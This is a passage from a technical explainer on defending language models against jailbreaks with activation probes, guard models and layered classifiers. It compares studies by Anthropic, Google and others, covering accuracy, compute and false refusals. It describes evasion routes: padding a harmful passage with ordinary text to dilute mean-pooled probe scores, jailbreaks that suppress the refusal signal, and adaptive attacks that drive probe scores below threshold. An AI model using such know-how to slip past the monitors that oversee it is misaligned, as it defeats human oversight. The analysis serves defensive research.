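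They tested it on ten collections of requests, each half harmful and half harmless, and compared it with the model's own refusals. The scores below are macro-F1, which rewards catching harmful requests without flagging harmless ones. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0.5, and flagging everything scores 0.33. WildJailbreak, one of the ten collections, consists of jailbreak attempts.

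| Model | Refusals, all ten | Detector, all ten | Refusals, WildJailbreak | Detector, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.515 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 0.574 | 0.837 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.552 | 0.854 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.483 | 0.907 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.606 | 0.884 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.888 | 0.943 |

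The gains were largest for the models with the weakest refusals, where a detector would be most useful. On Llama-3-8B, the detector's average score was slightly higher than those of two trained guard models, WildGuard (0.880) and Qwen3Guard (0.877). On Llama-2-7B, the detector helped little against jailbreaks, and on another collection of attacks it did worse than the model's own refusals (0.797 against 0.832).

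These scores show that the activations contain more information about harm than the refusals reveal. They do not show how many harmful answers the detector would prevent, because a model that neither refuses nor helps counts as having missed the request. They also do not establish that the detector is precise enough for a public service. It flagged 58% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because safety systems tend to refuse them, while Llama-3-8B itself refused 67%.

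### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The detector reads a refusal direction, so its success can't show whether a model represents harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They found the clearest sign of harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and the clearest sign of refusal at the final token before the answer begins. Only the standard tokens that mark the end of the user's turn come between the two.

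They then added each direction to the activations while the model processed harmless instructions. Adding the harmfulness direction led the model to treat the instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly made it refuse without changing its judgement of their harmfulness. This difference suggests that the two directions are separate signals.

This separation would explain how some jailbreaks work, since they weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. It is therefore better to label a probe's training examples by whether the request is harmful than by whether the model refused it. A probe trained on refusals may learn the refusal signal and miss harmful requests that use these jailbreaks.

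Yin and colleagues cite a compatible account by Zhou and colleagues (2024), who used probes to trace how safety training turns ethical concepts in the early layers into refusals later on. Yin and colleagues' data are consistent with jailbreaks interrupting this process, but they measured only one direction and left out the MLPs, so they can't establish where the interruption happens.

### Which layers and tokens to read

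The first few layers are usually a poor choice for a detector to read because their activations contain little context. Among the layers Yin and colleagues examined, the heads that best separated harmful from harmless requests were mostly in layers 4 to 9 of Llama-3-8B and 6 to 11 of Llama-2-7B. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer from the middle of Gemini.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a single layer by joining the activations from every layer into one long vector. The probe can then combine evidence from different layers, but it has more weights to fit. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, it has 131,072 weights instead of 4,096.

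Which token the detector should read depends on what it judges. For a short request, the last token is a natural choice. But in a prompt that contains a whole codebase, a harmful passage may come hundreds of thousands of tokens earlier and barely affect the last token's activations. A detector that monitors an answer also has to produce scores as the model writes it. Both cases call for a score at every token and a rule for combining the scores.

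### Turning many scores into one decision

Let s₁, s₂, … sₙ be the probe's scores for the n tokens of a prompt, before the sigmoid. Kramár and colleagues compare several ways of combining them, which in simplified form are:

- mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- moving average: eⱼ = α × sⱼ + (1 − α) × eⱼ₋₁, followed by the highest e
- attention: Σ aⱼ × sⱼ, with aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σ exp(uₖ)
- maximum: the highest s
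- rolling window: the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens

In the moving average, α controls how quickly old scores fade, and Kramár and colleagues set it to 0.5. In the attention version, a second weighted sum, u, uses learned weights to determine how much each token counts. Their actual probes first pass each activation vector through a small neural network, and many use several sets of weights in parallel.

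A toy example shows how the methods differ. Harmless tokens score −1, a harmful passage consists of ten tokens that each score 6, and the detector flags any prompt whose combined score is above 0. For the attention version, u is 4 for high-scoring tokens and 0 for all others. The last column is for a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 5.

| Method | Harmful passage in 1,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 100,000 tokens | Harmless 1,000 tokens, one stray |
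|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.93 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| Moving average | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 1.49 | −0.96 | −0.69 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling window | 6.00 | 6.00 | −0.40 |

The 10-token harmful passage has a mean score of 6 on its own. Adding 990 harmless tokens, each scoring −1, lowers the mean to (10 × 6 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.93, and the detector misses the passage. An attacker can therefore evade the detector by adding ordinary text, without disguising the harmful passage. With attention, each harmful token gets about 55 times the weight of a harmless one, which is enough to detect the passage in 1,000 tokens but not in 100,000.

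Taking the maximum solves dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, a length Gemini accepts, would trigger a flag 59% of the time. The rolling window is a compromise. It ignores the rest of the prompt but requires high scores across several neighbouring tokens, so it could still miss harm that shows up in a single token.

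Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that combines the rolling window with attention weights. No design was best on every kind of data, but this one handled long prompts well despite being trained only on short ones. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. Starting from an attention probe, it arrived at designs that take a maximum, which suggests that the researchers' preference was not arbitrary. The design mattered far more than luck in training. Moving from the simple mean to the best design reduced the weighted error about 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 training runs typically did.

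### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe that monitors a model's answers can stop a harmful one before the model finishes it. To do this, the probe must score every token, but training labels usually apply to a whole exchange between user and model. Cunningham and colleagues found a way to train a token-by-token probe on such labels.

The ordinary loss at each token is −log p if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the probe's estimate that it is harmful. Suppose two answers to the same question open with the same general introduction to chemistry. One goes on to explain how to make a toxic agent, and the other stays harmless. Since attention only looks back, the activations over the shared introduction are identical, and the probe has to give both the same p. The combined loss there is

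−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Ordinary training therefore pushes the probe to rate a harmless introduction as 50% likely to be harmful. As a forecast of how the answer will end, that is reasonable. As a judgement of the text so far, it is wrong, and it leaves less room between harmless openings and real harm when the operator sets a threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They first smoothed the scores by averaging over the last M tokens:

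z̄(t) = (1/M) × [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)]

where z(t) is the weighted sum at token t, before the sigmoid. With M = 16, one token with an unusually high score can't easily trigger a flag, whereas a harmful passage usually keeps the scores high for long enough.

They also changed how much each token counts towards the loss:

L = Σ ω(t) × ℓ(y, σ(z̄(t))), with ω(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(t′)/τ)

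Here y is the label of the whole exchange, ℓ is the ordinary loss, σ is the sigmoid, and the sums start at token M, the first with a full window. The weights ω add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score for harm is highest. The constant τ, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large τ weights all tokens equally.

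A harmful exchange might have just two scored positions, a harmless opening with z̄ = −3 and a later harmful passage with z̄ = 3. Both scores are correct. Yet the ordinary loss is 3.05 at the opening and 0.05 at the passage, an average of 1.55, and training would push the opening's score up. The new loss gives the opening a weight of only 0.0025, which brings the total to 0.06, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

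If the same exchange is harmless, the high score at the later passage is a false alarm. The ordinary average is again 1.55, but the new loss is 3.04 because it puts nearly all the weight on that mistaken score. This asymmetry matches how the detector is used, since a single flag is enough to cut off an answer.

### What made the probe work

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with the static collection described earlier, in which human testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the testers had contributed to the training data. Every version again had to meet the 0.1% limit on WildChat refusals.

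The probe trained without smoothing or weighting let the most attacks through. Each change helped on its own, and combining them worked best. The combination also outperformed a loss that used the highest estimate so far as the prediction at each token. That loss resembles how the probe is used, but it adjusts the probe through only one token at a time. Phasing the maximum in gradually during training still did worse than the combination. Smoothing worked best over a window of around 16 tokens, and shorter or much longer windows made the probe worse.

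Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the probe that read every layer, and more often against every version that read fewer. At the same WildChat refusal rate, the all-layer probe beat a small external guard model and almost matched a larger one that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. More training data would probably not have helped, since the probe did as well when trained on a quarter of the available exchanges as when trained on more.

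The 1.4% figure is impressive for a weighted sum, but it may be too low. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged the answer at any point, though a late flag could come after the user had seen harmful details. They also cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test did not cover the very long prompts that trouble many probes. And because the attacks were static, the test can't show how the probe alone would fare against someone trying to get past it.

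For live use, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the 16-token average with a moving average, so the system has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

### Probes in commercial products

Google and Anthropic both say they use probes in products. Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect attempts to use it for cyberattacks. These attempts are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers.

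At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues built a probe into the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. By September 2026, the company was also using a probe for cybersecurity. Anthropic says this probe screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The system combines the verdicts of the probe and that model to determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with weaker hacking abilities.

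Anthropic trained these cyber classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges and imitations of the jailbreaks it was most worried about, then repeatedly added new attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. Anthropic also uses probes for monitoring, and it had a language model grade a sample of relevant traffic from them to check how often its safeguards blocked legitimate searches for software vulnerabilities.

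## The case for layering detectors on a trained model

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and also run a detector on it, so an attacker has to get past both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this "defense in depth". The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs classifiers that block them as they arrive, and checks past use for patterns of misuse. It considers each layer imperfect but expects the combination to make misuse very difficult. It also counts access controls as a layer.

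The layers also do different jobs. Safety training applies to every subject, and a trained model can partially answer a borderline question. A detector usually covers a few kinds of severe harm, but operators can replace it quickly. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic had an improved classifier ready by the end of the month. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

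Operators can make a detector overcautious about one subject without making the model overcautious about everything. Anthropic has its cybersecurity classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary will probably get only low-risk help. It chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model is better at hacking. Even so, the updated classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

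Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers, which were guard models, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The model had its own safety training in both cases, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that the training did not. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and led to refusals of a further 0.38% of harmless requests.

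### A probe in front of a guard model

Cunningham and colleagues wanted to reduce both of those costs while making the defence harder to break. In their new system, Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout every exchange. If its score passes a fairly low threshold, the system sends the exchange to a guard model, which the researchers had fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores:

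z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard)

Each z is a score before the sigmoid, so positive values point towards harm. Suppose the system blocks anything above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the guard model gives −3, the result is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the exchange continues. If the guard model instead gives −1, the result is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange, although the guard model alone would have allowed it.

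The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. It flagged 0.05% of requests, or about one for every 110 that the probe escalated. A false alarm from the probe usually uses some extra computation and doesn't affect the user, so the researchers could set its threshold low enough to catch many more attacks. However, the guard model only checks exchanges that the probe escalates, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low gets past both detectors, and only the model's own training can stop it.

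Combining the scores also seems to improve accuracy. On the static collection of about 7,000 exchanges, the probe and the guard model together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. They also did better than a pair of guard models. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges they reported results on, which can exaggerate the benefit of combining. The exaggeration was probably small here, because equal weights worked almost as well.

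### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs by paying people to attack all four. Testers tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it worked on all eight.

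| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard models for requests and answers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| One guard model that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small guard model, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
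| Probe, then guard model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Two changes account for the large reduction in compute. In the cascade of two guard models, the small model processed all traffic and used about 77% of the compute, while the larger one processed about 10% of traffic. Replacing the small model with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 23% of the total, and escalating 5.5% of traffic instead of 10% reduces that by almost half. The cascade's compute therefore falls from 27.8 to 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55 = 3.5, which matches the table. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

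The evidence that the new system is more robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no universal jailbreak. One success is too few to estimate a precise rate. If the system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two guard models, 198,000 independent attempts would produce 1.7 successes on average, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because testers learn from earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent.

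Before testing the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and changed the bounties to reward universal jailbreaks more heavily. These changes may have made the later tests harder to withstand, so the table may understate the improvement.

The guarded model also changed, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. If that finding is right, the model's own safety training adds little protection against determined testers.

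A bounty programme can also miss serious weaknesses. Participants in the programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two guard models, which had no probe, but outside experts found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues built a similar cascade for detecting cyberattack requests, but with two thresholds on the probe:

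- at or below the lower threshold, treat the request as harmless
- at or above the upper threshold, treat it as an attack
- in between, use the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model with instructions for spotting attacks

The probe can therefore flag a request on its own, which Anthropic's probe can't do. In uncertain cases, the language model's classification replaces the probe's, whereas Anthropic's system averages the two scores.

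When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The cascade could also achieve a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deferring too many cases made the results worse, so the probe was evidently more reliable than Flash on requests where the probe was confident.

The probe and Flash were weak against different attacks. The probe missed 2.4% of a set of ready-made jailbreaks, and Flash missed 8.7%. On requests that another model had reworded, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. These differences help explain why the combination works, but the error bars are wide and overlap in most settings. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

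### How much a second layer helps

Suppose two detectors examine the same input and either can block it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance of this is

P(both miss) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The product p₁·p₂ is the chance of a joint miss if the detectors fail independently, and the remaining term adjusts for any tendency to fail together.

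With p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, the square root is 0.16. At ρ = 0, the pair lets through 4% of attacks, so the second detector stops four fifths of the attacks that the first one misses. At ρ = 0.6, the pair lets through 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%, and the second detector stops about a third of the attacks that the first one misses. At ρ = 1, it stops none of them.

The formula also applies when one of the layers is the trained model, whose "miss" is a harmful answer. In Wang, Ji and colleagues' test of Llama Guard, the miss rates were 23.7% for the model alone, 70.4% for the guard model alone and 22.7% for the two together. If the layers had failed independently, the combined rate would have been 16.7%. The implied ρ is about 0.31, close to 0.36, the highest value possible with these two miss rates. A correlation can reach 1 only when both layers have the same miss rate, so a low ρ doesn't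 by itself show that a layer adds much.

Layering detectors catches more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests independently, and either can block a request, together they refuse 1.99%. That share falls if the detectors tend to flag the same requests, but this overlap also makes the pair weaker against attacks.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences on five attacks they selected from 19. Their 15 defences included neither probes nor safety training. On average, the small filter Prompt Guard reduced attack success to 46% of its original level, and the larger WildGuard reduced it to 20%. Together they reduced it to 13%, compared with the roughly 9% expected if their failures were independent. Adding a third guard model, which reduced attack success to 30% by itself, brought the figure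 down to 5.8%, about twice what independence would predict. These comparisons are rough because they multiply averages over several attacks, but they suggest that guard models share some failures and still gain from being combined.

Luo and Han's strongest combination, five guard models and a step that modifies the request, cut attack success by 97.4%. Used with two newer models, it rejected about 8% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Prompt Guard and WildGuard rejected 1.2% of the same set, and the models alone rejected none. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so the combinations could stop far fewer attacks by someone who knew which defences to expect.

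### A seven-layer stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, used attacks aimed at the safeguards themselves. They point out that people often recommend layering on the assumption that different safeguards fail on different inputs, but nobody had measured whether they do. Their main tests used Vicuna-7B, a chat model with weak safety training, because shared failures are hard to measure unless attacks often succeed. They repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses much more readily.

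They assembled seven safeguards:

- a filter that flags text the model finds improbable
- a statistic that flags unusual tokens
- a guard model with 8 billion weights, which checks both the request and the answer
- a linear probe on a middle layer
- a linear probe on an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a vote, in which the model answers several slightly altered copies of the request and the system follows the majority

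For the safeguards with adjustable thresholds, the researchers chose settings meant to block 1% of a separate set of 805 ordinary instructions. They then tested each safeguard with an automated attack that used full knowledge of how the safeguard worked to try to get a harmful answer to each of 100 requests. They ran this attack three times from independent starting points. They also tried a second family of attacks, which generated prompts differently and used about a thirtieth as many candidates.

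The test for false refusals used 100 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Attack success, first family | Attack success, second family | Harmless counterparts refused | OR-Bench refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
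| Unusual-token statistic | 74% | 24% | 8% | 16% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% | 17% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven together | 2% | not reported | 83% | 99.5% |

Only the guard model gave much protection against the first family, but it stopped very little of the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the second family's attempts failed against the guard model, but 78% failed even with no safeguard. The refusal prompt did nothing against the first family but reduced the second's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who tested only the first family would probably keep the guard model and discard the prompt, which could be a mistake.

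### Correlated failures without shared blind spots

For each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests the first family of attacks could get past it and have answered. They then calculated the correlation between the results for all 21 pairs of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Under the formula above, correlations like these would make a second layer much less useful.

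However, the researchers ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards. The results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62 because some requests were easier to get answered than others. No pair of safeguards had a correlation more than 0.026 above this baseline. The three estimates behind the baseline differed by up to 0.094, so an excess that small is not meaningful. When the researchers accounted for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation among the 15 pairs of safeguards fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

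The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. The experiment gives no reason to think this was due to blind spots shared by particular safeguards, but it can't rule this out because the uncertainty about each pair was large. The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, but neither blocked a single attack prompt, so their agreement can't come from a shared way of recognising harm.

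Pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, and its correlation with the middle-layer probe was 0.063. The guard model blocked almost everything, so its results had little variation for another safeguard's results to match. The low correlations are therefore not evidence that it complements the other safeguards.

These correlations can't be used directly in the joint-failure formula, which applies only when both layers receive the same prompt, because the attack used a different prompt against each safeguard. When the researchers ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts, four almost never blocked anything, while the guard model blocked 786. The improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because both let all 800 through.

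### Attacking the whole stack

An attacker faces all the layers at once, and testing each layer separately can't reliably show how strong the whole stack is. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the assembled stack. The first family of attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against all seven layers, compared with 3.0% against the guard model alone. That difference is too small to establish that the other six layers added any protection.

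Without the guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded against the six remaining layers combined, compared with 65% against the best single layer. The improvement was smaller than separate tests suggested, since all six layers had failed on only 47% of requests in those tests. The researchers also attacked four pairs as complete systems, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. One pair, the two probes, let 75% of attacks succeed, compared with 73% for the better probe alone.

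The stack also refused more harmless requests than separate tests suggested. In those tests, 60% of the harmless counterparts were refused by at least one safeguard, but the full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Some layers change what the model generates, and together they can cause refusals that none of them causes alone. On OR-Bench, the stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests. Nobody could offer such a system to the public, so its 2.3% attack success rate is weak evidence of what layering can achieve at an acceptable refusal rate.

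The stack also blocked a request whenever any one layer flagged it. A cascade like Anthropic's avoids much of this problem by running another check when the probe flags a request.

### A probe that worked until someone attacked it

In ordinary tests, the middle-layer probe distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and it blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form. But it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the first family of attacks had optimised against it. These attacks lowered the probe's scores by an average of 66 points, and the highest-scoring prompt scored −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

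The probe also blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts, though the researchers had chosen its threshold to aim for a 1% false positive rate. The early-layer probe was better at distinguishing between two collections of harmless text (AUROC 0.87) than between harmful and harmless requests (0.64), so it seems to have learned mainly about subject matter or style.

Llama-2 is the closer match to the case of a detector layered on a trained model, because its training was stronger. The middle-layer probe appeared to do better on it, blocking 48 of 100 attack prompts. But those were requests for which the attack had failed to find a way around the probe, and the undefended model had given a harmful answer to only one of the 48. In the test with 800 shared prompts, the probe blocked 514, almost all of which would have failed anyway. A detector can therefore have a high block rate while mostly blocking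 prompts the model would have refused on its own.

The guard model helped more on Llama-2, where it reduced attack success from 14.7% to 1.3%. None of 300 attempts against the full stack succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless request in both collections.

### Why Anthropic's probe looks more useful

Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's ranking of the 7,000 attack exchanges was less similar to their guard model's ranking than two guard models' rankings were to each other. All three detectors had learned from the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up signals that the guard models miss, which would explain why the combination worked so well.

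This result doesn't contradict Alotaibi and Ahmed's, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's researchers compared detector scores on the same exchanges, which people had written during earlier tests without trying to evade this probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared successes and failures after an automated attack had adapted to each safeguard. Two detectors can rank ordinary jailbreaks differently and still both miss a prompt designed to evade them.

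The probes also differ: Alotaibi and Ahmed's reads one layer of a small model and checks only the prompt, while Anthropic's reads every layer of a much larger model and keeps checking as the model writes its answer. Against Anthropic's probe, an attacker who disguises the request still has to get a harmful answer without raising the probe's score. That should make evasion harder, although neither study tests how much of the difference in results this explains.

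The 1,736 hours of testing are more relevant to determined attackers than the correlation, because testers had to get past the whole system. But Cunningham and colleagues did not run the same test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only the probe or only the guard model, so the result supports the complete system but does not show how much of its robustness comes from combining the two.

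## What each defence costs

Developers pay for safety training mostly before release, and any resulting loss of ability affects every user. Operators pay a small amount to run a detector on every request, and its mistakes mainly affect people whose legitimate requests resemble harmful ones.

### Training examples

Training a probe requires someone to label each example as harmful or harmless, but not to write a good answer to it. Safety fine-tuning also requires the answer and, for a reasoning model, the reasoning that leads to it.

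Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on only 3,175 examples. Of these, 1,928 were short requests for help with cyberattacks, selected and labelled by security experts, 1,206 were ordinary harmless prompts, and 41 were longer conversations that turned malicious. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 prompts, half about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models generated all of them from a written set of rules, and the researchers then varied them with translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates. Generating prompts this way takes far less expert time per example than having experts select and label them.

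More data of the same kind may not improve a probe, since the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ stopped improving after about a quarter of its data.

Safety training can also work with few examples. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, note that safety datasets for reasoning models have shrunk from 40,000 examples to about 1,000. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, on three of these smaller datasets, and also on just ten examples from each. Before safety training, 38.3% of its responses to harmful requests and jailbreaks were safe. This rose to between 88.4% and 98.2% with ten examples, and to between 98.4% and 99.5% with the full datasets. The researchers suggest that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed only a little training to act on that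 knowledge.

The ten examples also made the model refuse too much. It had answered every question in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but now answered only 30% to 52% of them. For two of the collections, the model still answered only about 50% after training on all 1,000 examples. The third collection includes harmless requests that the model should answer, and training on all of it raised the share of XSTest questions answered from 44% to 81%. So a few examples are enough to teach refusal, but much of the remaining data is needed to teach the model when not to refuse.

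Probes need harmless examples for the same reason. Kramár and colleagues drew many of theirs from real coding and chat traffic with personal information removed. A company with a popular service already has this material, but a small developer may have to buy or invent it.

### Compute for training

Running a language model takes roughly 2N operations per token, where N is its number of weights. Training takes about 6N, because it also involves computing how to adjust each weight. To train a probe, developers only run the model over the examples and collect its activations, which takes about a third as much computation as one round of fine-tuning on the same text.

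Fitting the probe to those activations takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it many times, and Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times.

Storing the activations can be harder than computing them. If a model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, at two bytes per number, the activations take up about 0.4 megabytes per token, or 0.4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token exchange. Cunningham and colleagues, whose probe reads every layer, found that moving this much data took far longer than recomputing it, so they reran the model during training. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer and stored its activations on disk, which let them train probes on much smaller machines than Gemini needs.

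Training a probe on very long prompts is expensive, even if it reads only a single layer. When Kramár and colleagues trained one directly on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations did not fit in their accelerator chips' memory, and swapping data in and out raised the cost of training to 22 times that of training on short prompts. The probe they selected had a design suited to long prompts but was trained only on short ones. Its weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts, so it avoided nearly all of the extra cost for a small loss of accuracy.

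*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long it took to fine-tune small models on 10,000 safety examples. Plain fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes and processed 4 million tokens. Adding 10,000 general examples, a common way to protect the model's other abilities, raised this to 4 hours 5 minutes and 25 million tokens. The reinforcement learning that companies apply to their largest models presumably takes far more computation, since the model has to generate many answers for scoring.

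### Compute per request

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the cost of a probe with Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights. They take it to have 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. A probe that reads all of them multiplies each number by a weight and adds the result to a total, which is two operations per number:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

As the guard model they take Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights:

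2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The guard model needs about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe. Even if the protected model had twice as many layers as assumed, each twice as wide, the guard model would need more than 5,000 times as many operations as the probe, which would need about 1.5 million.

The protected model uses about 54 billion operations per token. The guard model adds 15% to that, and the probe adds 0.0007%. This difference is a strong reason to use a probe instead of a guard model, or in front of one, as in the layered systems described earlier.

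Safety training adds no computation to each token, so the probe's low compute use is not a reason to choose the probe instead. Suppose developers fine-tune the 27-billion-weight model on 4 million tokens. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the fine-tuning uses as much compute as serving 12 million tokens. The guard model would use the same amount after about 80 million tokens of traffic, and the probe after about 1.7 trillion. For a company that serves a large model to the public, both the fine-tuning and the probe are tiny expenses, so the choice between them has to depend on their other drawbacks.

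Some kinds of safety training do increase the compute a request uses. A model trained to reason about a written policy may write out that reasoning before it answers, and each extra token takes the full 54 billion operations. Fifty tokens of such reasoning would use as much compute as the probe needs to read 7 million tokens. But a short refusal uses less compute than a full answer.

Operators can also choose detectors that need more compute than a probe alone but less than a full guard model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several on requests about biological weapons. One adds a question at the end of the prompt, asking whether the prompt contains dangerous biological information, and applies a probe to the activations there. Another retrains a copy of the model's final layer as a classifier and reuses the computation from all earlier layers. The figures below are percentages of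 the compute needed to run the protected model. Several are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret.

| Detector | Extra compute | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a guard model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between guard models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
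| Retrained copy of the final layer | 4.25% | About the same as a guard model costing 25% |

The attacks in this test were static, and none targeted these detectors, so the ranking could change under attacks that do.

A detector can also make users wait. The first two probes finish almost as soon as the model has read the prompt, while the other two methods need some extra processing by the large model. When the detector checks answers, a probe can score each token as the model produces it, but a separate guard model is always at least one step behind.

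### The safety tax

Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training

where the score comes from tests unrelated to safety.

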